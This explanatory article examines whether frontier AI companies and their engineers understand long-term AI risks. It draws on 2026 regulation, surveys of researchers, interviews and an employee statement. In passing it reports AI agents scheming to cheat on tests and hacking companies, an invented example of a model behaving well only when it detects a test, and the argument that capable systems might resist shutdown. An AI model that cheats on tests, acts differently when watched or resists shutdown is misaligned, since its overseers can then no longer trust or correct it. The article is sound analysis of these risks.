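# Do AI companies and their engineers understand the long-term risks of unregulated AI?

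## What would it mean for a company to understand a long-term risk?

People inside and outside the few companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether those companies understand the harm it could do in the long run. Some critics think the leaders and engineers don't see the danger, or are reckless about it. Sceptics think the danger is exaggerated. Others suspect the companies of exaggerating it themselves, because warning people about a product's power also advertises it. The dispute is hard to settle partly because "understand" can mean several things for an organisation with thousands of employees.

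### The companies

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, the programs that answer questions, write software or carry out tasks on a computer. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a centre-left think tank, counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the American developers with a clear lead. It places Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft in a second group, with DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the Chinese developers. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, also belongs on the list.

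A few people make the decisions for these companies. When President Donald Trump sought the industry's agreement to a safety accord in September 2026, six executives signed it, from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Associated Press).

### The long-term risks in dispute

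A long-term risk is the chance of large or lasting harm to society from AI that is more capable or more widely used than today's. By contrast, a chatbot that gives a customer the wrong refund policy has a defect that its maker can fix. Existential risk is the most extreme long-term risk, in which humanity could die out or permanently and severely lose control over its future. Four long-term risks come up often.

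The risk of losing control comes from how companies make these systems. Developers train a model on huge amounts of data instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, so they cannot look up what it will do in a new situation. Alignment is the work of making a system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. If that work failed in a system far more capable than people, people might be unable to correct it or switch it off. The sponsors of three state AI laws already see small versions of this problem. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of AI agents that schemed to cheat on tests and hacked real companies. Experts disagree about whether such episodes are early signs of something much worse or faults that better engineering will remove.

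Catastrophic misuse can happen even when a model does what it is told. A person or a government could use a capable model to build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, distinguishes this from the danger of "AI itself becoming a bad actor". He told Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, that misuse had already arrived, with fake videos and cyberattacks, and that AI-assisted viruses might follow very soon. The two dangers need different remedies, because a company can refuse a dangerous customer, but that does nothing about a model with the wrong goals.

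Concentration of power is the risk that whoever controls the best AI systems will gain a lasting advantage over competitors, citizens or other states. That could be a company or a government, and safety rules could increase the danger from a government. The Center for American Progress fears that a president with a secret say over releases could hold back one firm's model while approving a rival's, or give one political party early access before an election.

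The last of the four risks is that AI may change work, politics and security faster than institutions can adapt, even if nobody intends harm and perhaps without any single disaster. Mass job displacement is the usual example. Automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers, could accelerate the change by producing more capable systems sooner. Bores and colleagues, who are legislators, conceded that AI was likely to advance faster than governments currently act. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, House Speaker Mike Johnson made a similar point about an earlier congressional report on AI, saying its principles had been "rendered obsolete" by technological progress.

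### What "unregulated" means at the end of 2026

Governments already regulate advanced AI in part. Ordinary law applies to it. For example, OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit under a California computer-crime statute over a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI can't use the fact that the system acted autonomously as a defence. A few governments have also written rules specifically for frontier models.

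California's Senate Bill 53, a September 2025 law already in force, covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework that states which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model and, normally every three months, send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from models they use internally. A critical safety incident must be reported within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

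The law lets a company choose its own danger thresholds, then obliges it to keep to what it has written. It also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. This definition covers misuse and loss of control, but a company could comply in full without ever examining concentration of power or a slow upheaval in the job market, which fall outside it.

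New York and Illinois have followed California. The final version of New York's RAISE Act, signed in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require risk-management documents and incident reports, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Illinois went further by requiring annual outside audits of the leading companies, though the auditors will test whether a company meets its own standards, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The audit requirement begins in January 2028. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because the companies operate nationwide.

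The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers general-purpose AI models in the EU. California requires companies to publish their disclosures, while the EU requires them to send comparable information directly to regulators (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). According to the compliance site ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

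US federal arrangements are formally voluntary. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed officials in June 2026 to design a framework through which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on their cyber capabilities. The order explicitly states that it does not create a mandatory licence or permit requirement.

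The government's next actions cast doubt on the word "voluntary". Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, which forced the company to withdraw them temporarily. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and it waited until July for approval of a broad launch. The Center for American Progress concluded that the country now has a de facto licensing system, though it allowed that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate. In *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the Washington think tank CSIS had judged the order timid. The legal forum Just Security argued that a president could not lawfully impose licensing this way without authority from a statute. These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because CSIS and Just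 Security were assessing the order's wording, while the Center for American Progress was assessing what officials did after it. Outsiders cannot easily check who is right about the framework itself, because the White House finalised it in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The September accord is voluntary. The six companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found no enforcement mechanism, and Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies already did some of these things or had promised to. The text leaves open turning the steps into law later, but Congress is at an impasse over federal legislation, which Trump opposes.

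"Unregulated" is therefore accurate only in a narrow sense. American companies must document how they handle certain catastrophic risks, and must soon let auditors check that they follow those documents. But none of the three state laws sets a level of risk above which a company may not train or release a model. Companies mostly make that judgement themselves, so it matters how well they understand the risks.

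### Four levels of understanding

A company has no mind of its own, so "the company understands" is shorthand for something about its people and the way they make decisions. Four levels are worth keeping apart:

1. A person has met the argument. An engineer can explain, for instance, why a system might behave well in tests and badly afterwards.
2. The person finds the argument credible, enough to think the danger could be real and deserves attention.
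3. The knowledge reaches those who decide. The people who approve a release or set a budget hear about the danger in a form that conveys how serious it is.
4. The knowledge changes what they decide. They test for longer, restrict a release, move money or drop a project, and would not have done so otherwise.

Surveys and interviews mostly provide evidence about the first two levels. Evidence about the third comes from internal documents and former employees' accounts, and evidence about the fourth comes from what companies do.

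A company can pass one level and fail the next, as in this invented case. Ruth tests models at a company that is six weeks from a launch. She notices that the new model follows its safety rules when a prompt looks like a test and breaks them more often when it does not. She knows the argument that a system could learn to behave only while someone is watching, and she thinks this may be a small instance of it. She writes a nine-page report. Her manager, who has forty other problems to deal with, lists it as "inconsistent test results, low priority". The chief executive reads the list and approves the release. Ruth understood the danger, but the company failed at the third level.

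In a second version, the nine pages reach the chief executive, who reads them all, finds them worrying and asks how long a proper investigation would take. Ruth says three months. A competitor is launching in two weeks, so the release goes ahead unchanged. This time the company has passed the third level and failed the fourth. Nobody here is ignorant, so a remedy for ignorance, such as a training course, would not have changed the outcome.

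The fourth level is also easy to misread from outside. If the launch had slipped by three months because a data centre was late, the delay would have looked like caution. Real cases are hard to interpret for the same reason. In late September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that the company was "pacing" its progress, which sometimes meant not training a model at all. If those concerns caused the halt, the halt is evidence of the fourth level, but one would have to know what the company would have done without them to be sure.

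Hinton's complaint about the industry concerns what people focus on, which shows why the levels need separating. He told Rogelberg that short-term profit drives the companies' owners, and that researchers follow their curiosity from one technical problem to the next without starting from the future of humanity. A researcher could know and believe the argument for existential risk and still spend the week making a video generator more convincing.

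Experts disagree widely about how large the risks are. Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity, once it surpasses human intelligence, at 10 to 20 per cent. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, has for years dismissed the idea that AI threatens human survival. Both know the arguments well, so how worried an engineer is doesn't show how well they understand the risks. An unworried engineer may have followed the case for loss of control to the step where a capable system starts to seek power, and found that step unconvincing. Engineers can also pick up alarm or confidence from colleagues. A better test of understanding is to ask unworried engineers which step of the argument fails, and worried ones what evidence would reassure them.

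## How worried are AI researchers, and do they know the arguments?

Several groups have surveyed AI researchers about how likely a catastrophe is, what worries them most and which arguments they have heard. In one large survey, the typical researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparable. In a larger one, only about 3 per cent of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. These results are compatible, because the first measures how likely researchers think a catastrophe is and the second measures which risk worries them most. Most of the respondents work at universities, not at frontier AI companies.

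### The 5 per cent estimate

The 5 per cent figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). In October 2023 the researchers wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. They offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people, or 15 per cent, responded. Of these, 1,321 answered a question about how likely future progress in AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent. The mean was 16.2 per cent, because a minority gave much higher numbers.

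About 68 per cent of respondents thought that AI able to outperform people at every task was more likely to turn out well than badly. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Among those who answered a question about priorities, 70 per cent wanted society to put more effort into AI safety research.

These answers are three years old, and AI has advanced faster than the respondents expected. They thought AI would take another 22 years to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites an October 2026 *Le Monde* article whose headline quotes a complaint that OpenAI had "annihilated" a field of research.

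### Can anyone put a number on extinction?

Some people who received the survey objected to its questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer because many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, answered but regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without describing how it would happen. Critics also pointed out that AI Impacts, which ran the survey, has taken funding from groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that ranks AI among the most serious threats to humanity.

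The answers give grounds for caution. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents, chosen at random, a narrower question about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. The median estimate rose to 10 per cent. This is inconsistent, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so the narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one. Wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of progress. The combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. In another team's study, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on whether they had first seen the odds of other rare events, such as death by lightning.

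Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered the critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation did not mention risk, so worried researchers had no special reason to reply. Respondents who had discussed the subject a few times at most also gave a median of 5 per cent, so a bloc of campaigners can't have produced the figure. And someone who privately thinks the chance is one in a million would be more likely to write 0 or 1 than 5.

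Those replies are a good answer to the charge that the sample was slanted, but a weaker one to the charge that nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented event. Grace accepts that the forecasts are rough. In a 2022 study, superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate prediction) gave a median chance of 0.38 per cent for human extinction from AI by 2100, against 3 per cent for AI experts, as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues note in the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The 2023 survey therefore doesn't establish that the risk is one in twenty, but it does refute the idea that AI researchers as a group regard the danger as science fiction.

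### Why only 3 per cent name existential risk

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, avoided asking for probabilities because they thought such questions hide how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. In June and July 2024 they invited almost 100,000 people who had written AI papers to take their survey. About 7.6 per cent started it, and the team analysed answers from 4,260 people, about 4 per cent of those invited.

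Respondents also answered an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 replies into about fifty categories. The most common was malicious use (10.6 per cent), followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1). Existential risk accounted for 3.4 per cent.

The earlier survey's 5 per cent is an estimated probability of extinction, while the later survey's 3 per cent is the share of researchers who named existential risk as their greatest worry, so the two results are compatible. A researcher might give extinction a 5 per cent chance but name misinformation as her greatest worry because she is nearly certain that AI will flood elections with fake videos. If every researcher shared her views, the median estimate would be 5 per cent and nobody would name existential risk. Where the two surveys overlap, they agree fairly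 well. Grace and colleagues also asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved, and false information, the third most common worry in the later survey, ranked highest, with 86 per cent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

The 3 per cent also depends on where the team drew the lines between categories. Several others cover much the same fear:

| Category of greatest worry | Share of replies |
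|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI, such as superintelligence | 2.0% |
| Unspecified fears about safety | 1.6% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |
| **Sum** | **12.0%** |

Twelve per cent is a ceiling, because the team could put one reply in up to three categories, so someone who wrote about a misaligned system wiping out humanity may count twice. But extinction is only one long-term risk, and adding the effect on jobs and the concentration of power (3.9 per cent) raises the ceiling to 23 per cent. Some replies about malicious use may concern engineered pandemics and others ordinary scams, but the category does not separate them. O'Donovan and colleagues are right that existential risk doesn't dominate researchers' worries, but the 3 per cent understates how many are worried about the long term.

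### What counts as a catastrophe?

Newer estimates vary widely, mainly because they use different thresholds for how bad an event must be. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. One question was how likely AI is to cause the deaths of more than 10 per cent of the world's people within a five-year period by 2100. The median expert's answer was 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 10 per cent if it progresses so fast that machines can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work.

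For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues consulted 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and can then revise their own. The panel judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody adds new safeguards. It judged that five would still exceed 10 per cent with reasonable safeguards.

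That result sounds far more alarming than the institute's, but the panel's threshold was much lower. A financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe even if nobody died. For comparison, Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The categories also overlap, so the 24 figures cannot be combined into one, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). The panelists specialized in assessing AI risk, and some presumably chose that work because the risks worried them.

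| Survey | Event | Deadline | Experts' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | Median 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI causes over 10% of people to die within five years | 2100 | Median 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid progress) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | Median 62% |
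| Saeri and colleagues | AI with dangerous capabilities causes, for example, over 1 million deaths or $100 billion of losses | Late 2030 | Mean 21.5% |

Some published percentages measure something other than the probability of an event. According to a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), a post about the institute's expert panel, the institute reworded a result after criticism. The average expert had predicted that 23 per cent of panel members would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly, which is different from giving rapid progress a 23 per cent chance.

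Experts are more alarmed about AI than the public on some questions, but also more hopeful. The median member of the public gave a 35 per cent chance to the smaller AI disaster (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage), compared with the experts' 62 per cent. But when O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to weigh AI's risks against its benefits, only 9 per cent thought the risks were greater, compared with 28 per cent of the British public in a 2023 official survey. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, the Pew Research Center's survey of 1,013 AI experts also found them more optimistic than the public, though both groups wanted more regulation.

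### Have researchers met the arguments?

People can estimate AI risk without having followed the arguments about it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested researchers' familiarity with those arguments more directly. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading machine-learning conference, apparently in 2024. About 10 per cent replied, and the final sample was 111. Of these, 77 per cent (78 in the abstract) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 63 per cent had either never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the term.

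Instrumental convergence is the idea that capable systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means. A system whose only task is to keep a warehouse stocked can't do this once someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. More money and computing power would also help it, as they would with almost any other task. If the argument is right, a machine could resist control even if nobody had built in a wish to survive. The argument assumes that the system plans ahead to reach goals in the world, and that its training has not taught it to put people's instructions first. One of Field's respondents rejected the first assumption, writing that today's language models "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives".

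Field writes in the abstract that only 21 per cent of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, which makes the ignorance look worse than it was. In the detailed results, 21 per cent is the share who knew the idea fairly well or well. Another 63 per cent had at most heard of it, so the remaining 16 per cent must have known a little about it. At least 37 per cent had therefore heard of it, and probably more, because the 63 per cent includes people who recognised the name.

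Researchers can also know an idea without knowing its name. In the sample, 51 per cent agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. And 43 per cent were just as unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a standard concept in machine-learning theory, so gaps in vocabulary are common in the field. Only 33 per cent were unfamiliar with the phrase "AI alignment problem".

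The groups differed most on whether people exaggerate the risks and whether they could simply switch off a misbehaving system. These are average answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
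| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Existing methods can produce artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Field defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

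The sample included too few industry researchers to support strong conclusions about them. Field reports that they made up 16 per cent of the 111 participants, or about 18 people, but the true number seems to be smaller because the published percentages and averages fit a group of 14. The sample also included only seven or eight safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the study. Recruiting one or two different people could have noticeably changed the results for either group.

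The results for the whole sample are more reliable. Of all respondents, 77 per cent thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent thought people overstate them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since someone can take a danger seriously and still think that the people best known for warning about it exaggerate.

### Would they worry more if they knew more?

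Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. Among people who knew scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) well or fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that we can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were also less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Familiarity was associated with only about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion.

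The cause could also run the other way, because people who worry about a subject read about it. Grace and colleagues found a similar pattern and gave the same warning. Respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 9 per cent for extinction or similar disempowerment, against 5 per cent for those who had thought little. Career choice adds to the problem in Field's sample. Safety researchers know the vocabulary and are worried, so even a handful of them strengthens the correlation. The correlation therefore doesn't show that teaching other researchers the vocabulary would make them worry.

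Field included a small experiment, which is a better test of cause. Each participant read one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed. The experiment could have missed a modest effect, because the texts were short and only 87 people continued past them, but it gives no support to the idea that a quick introduction would make sceptics worried.

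A longer introduction did change some people's views. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, questioned 89 people before and after an hour-long event at Harvard in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the event, those who knew the arguments well were no more worried than newcomers. Afterwards, nine of the 15 people with little prior knowledge had raised their estimates of the risk, and none had lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts had lowered their estimates, and none had raised them.

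These people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their median estimate was already 50 per cent before it began. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study. Few of the audience were AI researchers. Even so, the result suggests that hearing the case for danger for the first time can raise someone's worry, though it doesn't show whether the new estimate is better than the old one.

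Field thinks sceptics may not know the safety literature, but many AI researchers think worried people misunderstand the technology. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, 55 per cent answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Both views could be right about some people. To find out, someone would have to take researchers who disagree, check that each can state the other side's argument accurately, and see how much disagreement is left.

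### The case that low worry is informed

The strongest argument that unworried researchers know what they are doing is that AI is a "normal technology", a view the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named in a 2025 essay. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant. They argue that a new model may appear overnight, but hospitals, banks and factories take years to reorganise around it, and move most slowly where mistakes are most dangerous. This gives people time to notice and correct problems. They add that people decide how much power to give a system, and can limit it with familiar tools such as access restrictions, monitoring and emergency shutdowns.

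A researcher who thinks this way can understand instrumental convergence well. She may accept that a system with long-range goals and wide powers would be dangerous, but doubt that anyone will build one soon or give it such powers. Her remaining worries would be about what people do with AI. O'Donovan and colleagues received mostly replies that describe such worries, and they interpret their results in the same way.

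Other answers suggest a considered disagreement about where the technology is heading. In an earlier survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. In O'Donovan and colleagues' own survey, 1 per cent of researchers who did not think AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, against 5 per cent of those who did. Hype was the main worry for 10 per cent of the first group and 2 per cent of the second. Grace and colleagues listed eleven traits that some AI systems might have by 2043. Taking actions to gain power was the only one that the median respondent thought less likely than not, and it is central to the argument that humans could lose control of AI.

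But an outcome that is "less likely than not" can still be a large risk, and a person would not board a plane with a 20 per cent chance of crashing. The argument from slow adoption is also incomplete, because if AI systems automate AI research, progress could speed up inside a company without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt anything. Grace and colleagues asked 299 researchers about a version of this argument, which holds that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. Rapid gains since the survey make it harder to argue that current methods are close to their limits, though they are weaker evidence about how fast institutions adopt AI.

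So researchers can be well informed and still have little worry. It is unknown how common this is, because unworried researchers were not asked in any of these surveys to explain the argument they reject.

### How much do the surveys reveal about company staff?

The largest surveys included people in industry but underrepresented them. Grace and colleagues compared samples of people who had answered their survey and people who had not, and found industry researchers only 61 per cent as common in the first group as in the second. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5 per cent among both industry researchers and academics. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 77 per cent of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. Researchers in firms were more likely than the others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks.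 They were also more likely to name hype (7 per cent against 4) or jobs (9 against 7) as their main worry, and almost none named the environment. Similar proportions in every sector believed that most people don't understand the potential risks of AI and that computer scientists are best placed to do so.

These figures include everyone with a corporate employer, so a respondent in "industry" could be training a frontier model or improving a supermarket's inventory forecasts. Some people at the frontier companies are much more worried than the median respondent. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 per cent, according to Klainerman. A few public statements can't show how common that view is among Hubinger's colleagues.

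## Do people inside the leading companies see the risks differently, and from each other?

The large surveys reached few people who train frontier models, but interviews, an employee petition and a widely read resignation suggest that company researchers take automated AI research more seriously than many academics do. These sources also suggest that views differ between companies and between ranks within a company, though the evidence for those differences is weaker.

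### Twenty-five interviews

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison. It draws on interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or for non-profits.

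The interviews were about automated AI research and whether it could start an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI would build a better one, faster than the last, until the process no longer needed people. Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The usual reason, raised in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other danger arrive sooner. In 17 interviews, people feared that institutions would fall behind. Six people feared that the first company or country to automate research would gain a lead nobody could close.

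The figure of 20 in 25 cannot be generalized to all AI researchers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven took part. They found seven of the participants by searching for papers on phrases such as "intelligence explosion", eight through workshops on related topics, and ten through recommendations and contacts from the safety fellowship that funded the work. They looked for critics too, but people who think the subject is silly are unlikely to publish on it or spend an hour discussing it.

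The contrast between companies and academia is more informative. Every participant at a frontier company described regular discussions of the subject at work. One said that leaders "talk openly" about the worries and raise them unprompted. Another said that even colleagues who did not believe in AGI joined in, whereas academics feared for their funding. A student said that researchers who raised such ideas in academia risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

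Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Views also varied within each group. One company researcher thought the change would be gradual and easy to observe, and one professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work. Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the possibility that AI could improve itself.

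### Why company researchers might differ from academics

One explanation is that company staff are closer to the evidence. A former company researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside remember what the models could do two and four years earlier, and which objections from that time turned out to be false. Events since the interviews have favoured this view. A PhD student doubted that language models could produce groundbreaking ideas. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), a year later an unreleased OpenAI model solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, and OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". Neither amounts to a new method of training AI or an intelligence explosion, but the company researchers' forecast of steady progress has held up better than the expectation that progress would soon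 stall.

Selection could produce the same gap. People who already expect AI to transform the world are more likely to apply to the companies building it, as some of the interviewees said. Joe Carlsmith, for example, spent years at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, before moving to Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude. Someone with that history could have become worried without seeing an unreleased model.

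Sceptics in the interviews offered a third explanation, that companies have a reason to exaggerate what their systems will do because they answer to investors. But academics have incentives too. One professor called scepticism part of academic culture, where "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough".

These explanations can be partly separated, because selection at hiring cannot account for people who change their minds years later. Axios reported that Hieu Pham, an OpenAI employee, wrote in February 2026, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing". Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, posted in September that he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast (reported in Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings*, 2026). These changes fit the idea that working closely on AI affects people's views, although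 people also pick up worry from colleagues. By contrast, the four former company researchers had mixed views on how clear the path was, which is odd if seeing the inside of a company is enough to convince people. But four people is a very small sample, and some may have left because they had doubts. Asking new employees the same questions on their first day and every year afterwards would be a much better test.

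### The certainty trough

Being close to a technology can also make people less sure about it. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a pattern called the certainty trough. The engineers who produced the accuracy figures had doubts because they knew how much judgement went into them. Outsiders also had doubts, especially those who favoured a rival weapon. The most confident people were in between. They were committed to the missile programme and used its figures, but had not produced them. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, this middle group forms the trough.

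If the idea applies to AI, the people who train and test models will be less sure of them than the managers, sales staff and customers who rely on them. How well this holds depends on what the uncertainty is about.

The company researchers in the interviews were more confident than the academics that AI will become very capable. In Field's earlier survey, safety researchers agreed most strongly that existing methods could produce AGI.

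The trough fits views on whether people can control such systems a little better. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that developers have methods to nudge models towards better behaviour "but nothing that can robustly align them". In Field's survey, safety researchers firmly rejected the claim that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, while other industry researchers were close to neutral. That looks like one side of the trough, if safety researchers produce the knowledge about control and the rest of industry mostly uses it. The other side is missing, because academics, who stand further away, should have been more doubtful than industry but were slightly more confident that we can always turn off such an AI. Grace and colleagues also found no gap between industry and academia in the median estimate of extinction risk. And safety researchers may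 have entered the field because they already doubted that AI is controllable.

The surveys also don't match what MacKenzie described, because they measured worry rather than uncertainty. A person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent may have reasoned carefully to that number, or may mean that nobody has any idea. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* notes that inside a lab the figure can be shorthand for the second. Testing the trough properly would require asking people at several distances from the work, such as a model tester, a product engineer and a salesperson at the same company, for an estimate and how far off they think it could be.

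### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of several companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They hope AI could make the future much better, but say this is not guaranteed. According to the statement, the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research. The signers say nobody knows how much this would speed up progress, but they see "a real risk" that capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. Society "may need the option to buy time", they write, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the world has no tools for slowing down together. They therefore ask the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

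Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, stresses that the statement asks for the option of slowing down to be ready in case it is needed. The statement doesn't ask anyone to slow down now, and it doesn't mention extinction.

By the end of the first day, 1,134 people had signed, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic's signers included its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed. At Google DeepMind, Anca Dragan, who runs safety and alignment work, and Jasjeet Sekhon, the chief strategy officer, added their names. Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist at Meta, did the same. By September the total was about 1,400.

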